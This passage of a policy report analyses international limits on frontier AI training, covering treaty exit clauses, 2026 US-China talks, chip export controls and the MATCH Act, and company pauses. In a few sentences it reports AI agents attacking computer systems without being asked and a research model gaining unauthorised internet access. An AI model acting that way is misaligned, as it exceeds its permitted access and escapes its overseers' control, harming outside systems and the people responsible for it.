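| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, with an arrangement for Taiwan | Every state where someone could train above 10²⁴ operations, probably dozens |
| Trager and colleagues | A small group of like-minded states | Most large markets and every state with a frontier developer |
| Finke | China and the 32 NATO members | The same 33, as long as no outsider catches up |

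If each government independently refused 10 percent of the time, the chance that all would accept would be 81 percent with two governments and 3 percent with 33. The real difference is probably much smaller, since NATO members usually consider the US position when deciding such things.

Finke's list also shows that existing alliances are a poor match for the countries that matter most for AI. It includes both home states and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as well as host states such as Malaysia and Singapore. For a limit close to today's frontier, Taiwan's cooperation would matter more than that of most of NATO.

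The designs that start small avoid having to get 33 signatures at once, but they don't need fewer governments in the end. They change the order in which governments decide and the choice each one faces. The United States and China would have to agree as equals, but a state that decides later could lose chips or markets if it refused, so it would be less likely to refuse than at the start. This is the best reason to think that a few governments would be enough, and it depends on the first few staying united while they press the rest.

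### If an outsider catches up

Finke considers in detail a case in which the agreement holds for three years and then a state outside it nears the limit. Finke makes the case harder by assuming that members can't switch off each other's chips. Little besides the damage to its reputation would then keep a great power from breaking its promise.

A state might be able to leave even a treaty with no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances when they agreed, and now face radically different obligations. Finke thinks this would likely cover an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A member making this argument would have to explain why the parties did not foresee an event that people were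 already discussing in 2026. An explicit exit clause would avoid this dispute.

Finke's clause would let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a member that detects this at once and gives notice the same day would be free to train again when the outsider's site is ready. Because the member already has its own data centers, it should be able to stay ahead.

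The timing leaves no room for delay, so a member that discovers the site a month late gives the outsider a month's head start. The calculation also assumes a limit so high that only a new data center of the largest kind could reach it. Under the MIRI limit, an outsider with 1,000 chips in an existing building could exceed it in 12 days, and no practical notice period, including four months, would be short enough.

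Scher and colleagues want 12 months because they worry about members leaving. In their design, a state can't respond to an outsider's progress by withdrawing and racing ahead, because it would have to give up its chips first. The members are supposed to stop the outsider instead, by force if necessary. Finke's design lets members resume training, so a single capable outsider could end the restraint for all 33. That prospect might discourage some outsiders, who would gain little from catching up if the leaders then pulled ahead again, but not one that only wants a model as good as everyone else's.

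Earlier arms treaties give some support to both approaches. Of the roughly 190 parties to the NPT, only North Korea has used the exit clause, and several governments dispute that its withdrawal was valid. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, partly because of the missile threat from states that had never joined it, which is close to Finke's scenario. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. A treaty with a strict exit rule can therefore still have members that cheat in secret.

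Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, and points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which nobody could leave for about its first 14 years. An agreement that covers more of the capable states can therefore bind its members more firmly, because each has less reason to insist on a way out. If training keeps getting cheaper, more states will become capable, and an agreement that covered every capable state when it began may no longer do so.

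### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks about AI in the autumn of 2026 but have not agreed to limit it. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

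The summit produced two smaller commitments. The Chinese and U.S. governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel to inform each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described these commitments in nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts considered the steps important.

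On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. According to the same article, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails when he agreed to the alert system in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The plans contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

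Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, but would not prevent anyone from training a larger model.

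Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which the two countries might move from today's relations to a full halt and eventually to safe superintelligence. The agreement on military AI resembles the first stage's declaration on prohibited uses, and the incident channel resembles the second stage's secure communications. The second stage also includes advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and data centers. Neither government has announced anything like these measures. Negotiations on a limit come in the third stage.

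Washington was also still trying to stay ahead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and said that this competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He could say so because that agreement does not weaken either country's competitive position. A limit on training would, and the main doubt about relying on these two governments is whether either would accept that. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

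## The view that chip-supplying governments can bind the rest

A government that refuses every agreement may still be unable to train a large model if other governments keep the necessary chips from it. On this view, the states to count are the suppliers, usually listed as the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. If these four acted together, they could limit a holdout's training without its consent.

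### From a design to a working chip

American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips used outside China. Nvidia is the largest of these companies, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design them. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors or more, so engineers lay it out with specialized software. Most of that software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, which has a German owner but does much of its work in the United States.

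A factory then prints the design on a silicon wafer. In the most demanding step, lithography, a machine uses light to copy the circuit from a patterned plate onto the wafer. Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon sell an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). Factories can also make advanced chips with DUV machines, but doing so takes more steps and wastes more wafers.

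Other machines deposit thin layers of material, etch them and check the result for defects. The leading makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2022, US regulators identified 11 types of advanced machine for which American technology had no foreign substitute. Japanese firms are also strong in silicon wafers and in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating needed for printing.

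TSMC uses all of this to make the processors in Taiwan. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory in a single unit.

In the table, shares without a date are approximate. Replacement times are rough judgments of how long a large, technically advanced state would need to catch up without foreign help, except in the row on other equipment, which gives CSIS's estimates for China.

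| Stage | Leading firms | State | Share of the market | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States | Nearly all leading AI chips outside China | A few years for a weaker chip |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States | About three-quarters | Several years |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan | Over 99% (2019); ASML has all of EUV | A decade or more |
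| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Dominant in several categories | Decades alone, one to two years with Dutch or Japanese help |
| Materials | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR | Japan | About half of wafers, most advanced photoresist | Several years |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips | A decade or more without foreign machines |
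| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all, about four-fifths of it South Korean | Several years |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most | A few years |

CSIS made its estimates in early 2023, before AI could do much engineering work, so "decades" may now be too long. The difference between its two figures matters more than either figure, because a cutoff that one supplier could sustain for decades might last only a year or two if another supplier helped the buyer.

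### Whether four states are enough

Which suppliers matter depends on what the holdout buys. Most countries buy finished chips. Either the United States or Taiwan could stop most of that supply alone, because the leading chips need both an American designer and a Taiwanese factory. The Netherlands and Japan would have less immediate influence over these buyers because TSMC already has its chipmaking machines, though its factories need a steady supply of Japanese materials. A holdout that makes its own processors, as China does, depends less on Taiwan and more on the states that sell machines, materials and memory.

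South Korea is missing from the usual list but matters in both cases, because Chinese processors need HBM just as American ones do. If the United States stopped selling and South Korea didn't, a buyer would lose only Micron, the smallest of the three producers. If South Korea stopped, Micron could not replace the lost volume for years, even if Washington wanted it to. The US government evidently agrees, because it restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports.

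The case for adding Germany is narrower. Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers that drive the EUV light source. ASML needs both companies to build an EUV machine. But a Dutch ban on exporting the machine already keeps the German parts inside it from reaching the buyer. Germany's decision matters if the Netherlands keeps selling, or if a Chinese company tries to build a rival machine and needs parts. In 2023, CSIS put the leading Chinese lithography company more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese, and expected it to struggle with reduced access to foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers.

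The list therefore has at least five states, and six if the holdout tries to build its own lithography machines. They do not all have to act for every input. As in the earlier arithmetic, one state can cut off an input only if no other state can supply it. The Netherlands alone can stop sales of new EUV machines, but stopping sales of immersion machines also requires Japan, and stopping sales of HBM requires both South Korea and the United States.

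### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty based on this control over supply. The treaty borrows from the NPT, whose Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set comparable safeguards for frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement would enforce them.

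Members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that fails to meet the safeguards. Members would also have to meet the safeguards themselves and keep track of the advanced chips they own. Belfield expects national rules to grow stricter over time. At first, developers would notify regulators of large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval before starting a run. Like Trager and colleagues' certificates, the safeguards would count as a restraint only if they included a hard limit on training.

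A non-member would lose access to the best AI chips but could still buy all others. The restricted chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the country could keep importing phones, cars and ordinary computers. If it later complied, members could resume sales.

Belfield would build the system in four stages:

1. Members give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
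2. Suppliers document each transfer, and auditors check a random sample of chips.
3. New chips carry security hardware, which might report their location, limit how many can work together or let members disable them remotely.
4. Members stop selling to states outside the agency.

Belfield thinks chips would be easier to watch than nuclear goods because so few companies make them. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Belfield places the key firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all allies or partners, so only five governments would need to participate actively in the agreement. Frontier data centers also use so much power that they are hard to hide.

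These numbers are good evidence that a refused buyer would struggle to find another manufacturer, but weaker evidence that members could track a chip after its sale. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, cloud providers and resellers in many countries, and thousands of dollars' worth fit in a suitcase. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be fairly small and insignificant. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, members would need the registry and audits in place before the threat to cut off supply could be very effective.

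Governments might join because they fear that an unsafe model trained elsewhere would harm them, or because they don't want their own regulated developers to lose business to what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Importers would also want to keep buying chips. But Belfield concedes that the agreement would look unfair to some of them, much as the NPT does to states without nuclear weapons, and that buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify.

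China is a larger difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which ordinary export controls do not. But if China stayed out, the agreement would begin without one of the two home states, and the suppliers would have to restrain China solely by limiting its supply of chips.

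### Chips that are already installed

A holdout can keep using the chips it already has after a cutoff. Belfield responds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation is soon out of date and a developer has to keep buying to remain competitive.

That is true while the frontier keeps moving. Under a restraint, however, the other developers stop at a fixed limit, and a holdout needs only enough compute to pass it. Suppose China devoted a tenth of its estimated 2 million H100 equivalents to a single training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those 200,000 would perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, ten times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and 10²⁷ in two months. An embargo that started today could not prevent either run.

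Waiting for existing chips to fail would not solve this quickly. If a tenth of them failed every year and nobody replaced them, more than half would still work after six years. Better algorithms would also let the remaining chips do more. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, one year of better algorithms would make up for about ten years of chip failures.

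Chipmaking machines are more vulnerable than chips to supplier controls because they need regular servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace parts. Some experts it cites think China's most advanced machines would all be unusable within a year without this service. Their estimate is untested, and Chinese engineers would have a strong reason to learn the work. Still, a ban on servicing could cut a holdout's own production much sooner than a ban on new machines.

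Supply control is therefore most useful against a state that has few chips and no factories to make them, since it can keep that state from becoming a holdout. Against China, it can slow the growth of the chip supply and so give more time, but it cannot enforce a limit that China could break with the chips it already has.

### How the suppliers came to act together in 2022 and 2023

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 7, 2022, after consulting its allies but without waiting for them. CSIS calls this a gamble. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and Washington wanted to show allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to do the same.

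The risk was that Dutch and Japanese companies would take over the business. They had avoided developing some machines because competing with established American firms would have cost billions for a small market share. With the Americans gone from China, the same investment could have been profitable, and the new suppliers might later have taken customers from the American firms elsewhere. China would then have been delayed by a year or two, while the United States would have lost sales and faced stronger competitors.

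By late January 2023, Washington had secured Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Officials told CSIS it was more an "understanding" than a "deal" because some details were unsettled. According to CSIS's sources, the two governments agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from replacing the American equipment. None of the three governments published the terms, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation. The Dutch had been refusing licenses for EUV machines since 2019, and Taiwan had said publicly that it would support the American rules.

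This took less than four months, and it is evidence that suppliers can overcome the temptation to wait for each other or to profit from each other's absence. But the conditions were favorable: few governments were involved, one of them moved first, all relied on American security guarantees, and they shared a concern about the target. Suppliers might be much less united against a holdout in the Gulf or in Europe that some of them regard as a friend.

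### Separate laws and one rule with a long reach

An understanding between governments still needs national law to take effect. The Netherlands introduced its license requirement in June 2023 under an EU regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade law to restrict 23 types of equipment.

CSIS finds that the allies also have no real equivalent to the US Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies. EU states have to use sanctions for that purpose, and Japan's list covers only organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Most allied controls grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls by consensus. Russia is a member, and adding a new item can take up to three years. The group's founding document also rules out measures aimed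 at a particular state, which would include an embargo on an AI holdout.

CSIS blames the law only in part. The allies can restrict goods on their own authority, as the Dutch and Japanese have shown, so enforcement staff and political will matter too. China has expanded its own powers with at least five laws since 2020, some of which apply beyond its borders. As the Netherlands moved closer to the American position in 2022, the Chinese ambassador warned of consequences.

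The United States can partly make up for its allies' weaker laws. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, or with machines that are the product of either. A chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American etching machines may therefore need an American license even if it never enters the United States. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any amount of US-origin chips. Under the rule, a chip is US-origin if an American machine helped make it, and CSIS concludes that effectively every chip on earth meets this definition.

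In principle, then, one government could impose controls that would otherwise require five or six. In practice the rule works only if foreign companies obey it, which they do because they need American parts, customers and banks. A company that could do without these would have less reason to obey. An ally could also retaliate or forbid its companies to comply. The United States has so far preferred to exempt some allied equipment while it negotiates. The rule reduces the number of suppliers that must agree, but using it over an ally's objections could damage the relationship on which the rest of the embargo depends.

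### The decision to sell H200 chips to China

In January 2026 the United States loosened one of the controls that it had pressed others to support. It began reviewing, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This followed a summit between Trump and Xi the year before and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On their way from Taiwan, the chips had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff.

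The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export control agency, pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had American licenses but that deliveries were negligible. China began to admit some chips in August, also case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The Chinese government wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they were short of compute.

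By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, with more memory. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore add roughly 30 percent to China's estimated compute at the end of 2025. A supplier that wanted to hold China below some limit probably would not have licensed them. Five governments may have been able to deny China these chips, but the one with the most power to do so chose to allow the sale, and China's own government kept most of them out.

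The episode also weakens the threat of a cutoff. A government that turns away the best chips on offer to protect its own industry has shown that it will give up some compute for independence. It would presumably give up more to keep a model it considered vital to its security.

### The MATCH Act

While the administration was selling chips, members of Congress were trying to make other controls harder to avoid. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does. Its main targets are ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

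Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original version, which would have banned sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restricted five named Chinese chip companies and given allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsor soon offered a milder text, though it kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

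The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the following procedure:

- Within 90 days, US agencies identify the equipment and components that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at a comparable standard. The text mentions optics and lasers as candidates, which could bring in Germany.
- Allies have 240 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect, including a presumption that they will refuse licenses. The Commerce Department may extend this once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
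- If an ally has not complied by then, the department must extend US controls to that ally's exports. It could claim jurisdiction over the equipment directly or restrict the American parts inside it.
- Servicing equipment at the most important Chinese chip factories would require a license.
- The department may lift the controls once the ally has adopted its own, and must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened them.

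The act would expire after five years. It would exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, which would protect the South Korean and Taiwanese firms with plants there.

In July lawmakers moved the act and two companion bills into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the step as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that case-by-case sales of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, could continue. The other companion bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track their AI chips abroad, according to a news report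 posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Such tracking resembles the first stage of Belfield's plan.

The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Sjoerdsma wanted the act removed from the defense bill and sought help from other EU governments. Xinhua is Chinese state media with an interest in the dispute, but it still gave the deadline for allies as 150 days.

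The dispute is partly about money. China accounted for about 30 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in the last full year, or nearly €10 billion, according to figures Manufacturing Dive took from the company's annual report. The Dutch government also objects on principle to American law governing what Dutch companies sell from the Netherlands.

The act gained the support of Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott on December 3, when he backed the chip bills for the defense package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. The act had not become law by December 8. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 for changes, but he expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed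 until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was on the way to Washington to argue against the act.

Nearly four years after the 2023 understanding, the suppliers still disagree about which machines to restrict, whether to service the ones they have sold and who decides. The Dutch do control exports, and their oldest restriction, on EUV, came before most of the American ones, but they resist losing more sales on terms set in Washington. An embargo to support a restraint would raise the same questions, with a wider range of targets.

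### Denying chips to a rival and stopping at home

Export controls are often the best available evidence of what supplier states would do to enforce a restraint, but they were designed for another purpose. In 2023 US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that America led China in AI by a couple of years and would not let it catch up. Denying chips to China protects that lead, whereas a restraint would require the United States to stop extending its lead.

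Supplier states have given up sales, in some cases worth billions, and risked retaliation to impose export controls for the sake of security, but none has yet given up the ability to train a more powerful model of its own. Even the MATCH Act limits what the United States gives up, since it forbids any extension for allies that would harm American companies' technological leadership relative to their allied competitors.

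Belfield's proposals reflect the same distinction. The members of the Secure Chips Agreement would regulate their own developers, but Belfield also explores a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Members could then use the agreement to control who trains the most powerful models, and how carefully, without ending that training altogether. The NPT likewise lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding others to acquire them.

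The purpose of a cutoff also affects how well it works as a threat. A state has more reason to accept a restraint if its chip supply depends on compliance than if it expects to be denied chips whatever it does. An unconditional ban such as the one in the AI Overwatch Act would leave American negotiators with less to offer China while it lasted. The H200 licenses show that Washington will sell to China as part of a bargain, but it tied them to trade relations and security conditions and did not ask for a limit on training.

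Supplier governments also have the least leverage over the United States, which has the most supplier power itself. Five of the eight or more frontier-capable developers are American, and if the United States were the holdout, the other suppliers would have to cut it off. Taiwan could do so in principle, because TSMC makes the processors that all five developers use. But Taiwan relies on American arms and support against China, and it is hard to imagine it withholding chips to make the United States accept a limit on AI.

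## The view that governments are the likelier holdouts

Counting by government assumes that companies are the reluctant party and that governments would make them comply. Sceptics think governments are often the reluctant ones. A government wants powerful AI for its armed forces and economy, and it can demand major concessions in return for its consent. It may also do what its leading companies want, or sign an agreement and then train a model in secret. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several American developers asked for slower progress, and both home states had to respond.

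### What the companies asked for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the request on September 12 and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

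The essay proposes that each developer give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some of this cooperation raises legal problems and would need government support. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with Amodei, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

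All this was looser than a restraint, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. A company that asks for a slower pace might still refuse a binding limit, so the September appeal is weak evidence that companies would accept what governments reject.

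### The American position

Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) takes his answer from a Reuters story. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories to answer for what they create, but also stressed staying ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relies on Reuters for its quotations from Johnson and Bessent.

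On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include all five American frontier-capable developers. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future laws, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

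Trump made his fullest statement on November 19, to the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of robust regulation," he said, according to the Bloomberg text in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". The second wording would leave room for an American law and perhaps for a deal between two countries. But in both versions Trump goes on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which would presumably include a limit on training.

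### The Chinese position

Chinese officials have talked more about the dangers but have not accepted a slowdown either. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that, on the weekend of Amodei's appeal, the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. The following Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American executives by criticizing "fear-mongering" and confrontation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

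The tone was warmer after Xi's visit to Washington. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither of them proposed a limit on training. On December 2, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI but does not speak for the government, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

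On December 8, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Spokesperson Mao Ning neither accepted nor refused. She said that governments should judge the extent of regulation precisely and improve their safeguards against loss of control, according to Zhang Han's *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (2026), a Global Times report. She also said that China supports work at the United Nations toward a framework with broad consensus.

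China's preference for negotiating at the UN affects the count of governments, because UN talks would give a say to many states that have no frontier developer and few chips. China could therefore favor a limit in principle and still insist on a forum where agreement is much harder.

Both governments have made these statements in public, and neither has had to respond to a concrete offer from the other. American officials would probably talk about staying ahead of China whether or not they were willing to stop if China did. We therefore can't tell from the statements whether each government would pause if it were sure the other would, as in part of the model by Roussel and colleagues. Still, the statements suggest that the 10 percent chance of refusal in the earlier examples is far too low for 2026.

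### What the companies stopped on their own

Some developers did pause parts of their work. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

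Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

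The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much less from Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks of pretraining that Anthropic gave up. The effect is small mainly because the company's research continued during the delay.

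Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in the group's model, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

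The pauses show that a company will sometimes slow itself down when no government requires it. None of them bound the company, since each company set its own end date and could have resumed earlier. They were also short because, as the companies openly say, they can't stop for long while their rivals continue. According to the journalist who questioned Mao, Amodei opposes any pause by the industry without a global agreement that includes China. Lifland agrees that China has to be involved, but for a different reason. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

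### Military and economic advantage

The simplest reason to expect a government to refuse a limit that its companies would accept is that the government may fear losing a war, while a company that stops training loses sales. The closest thing to a test of this is Segal's account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal interprets this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. The company wanted limits and its government resisted them, though the limits were on the use of a finished model, not the training of a larger one. Segal also writes that China has spent a decade on a plan to move civilian technology such as AI into its armed forces faster.

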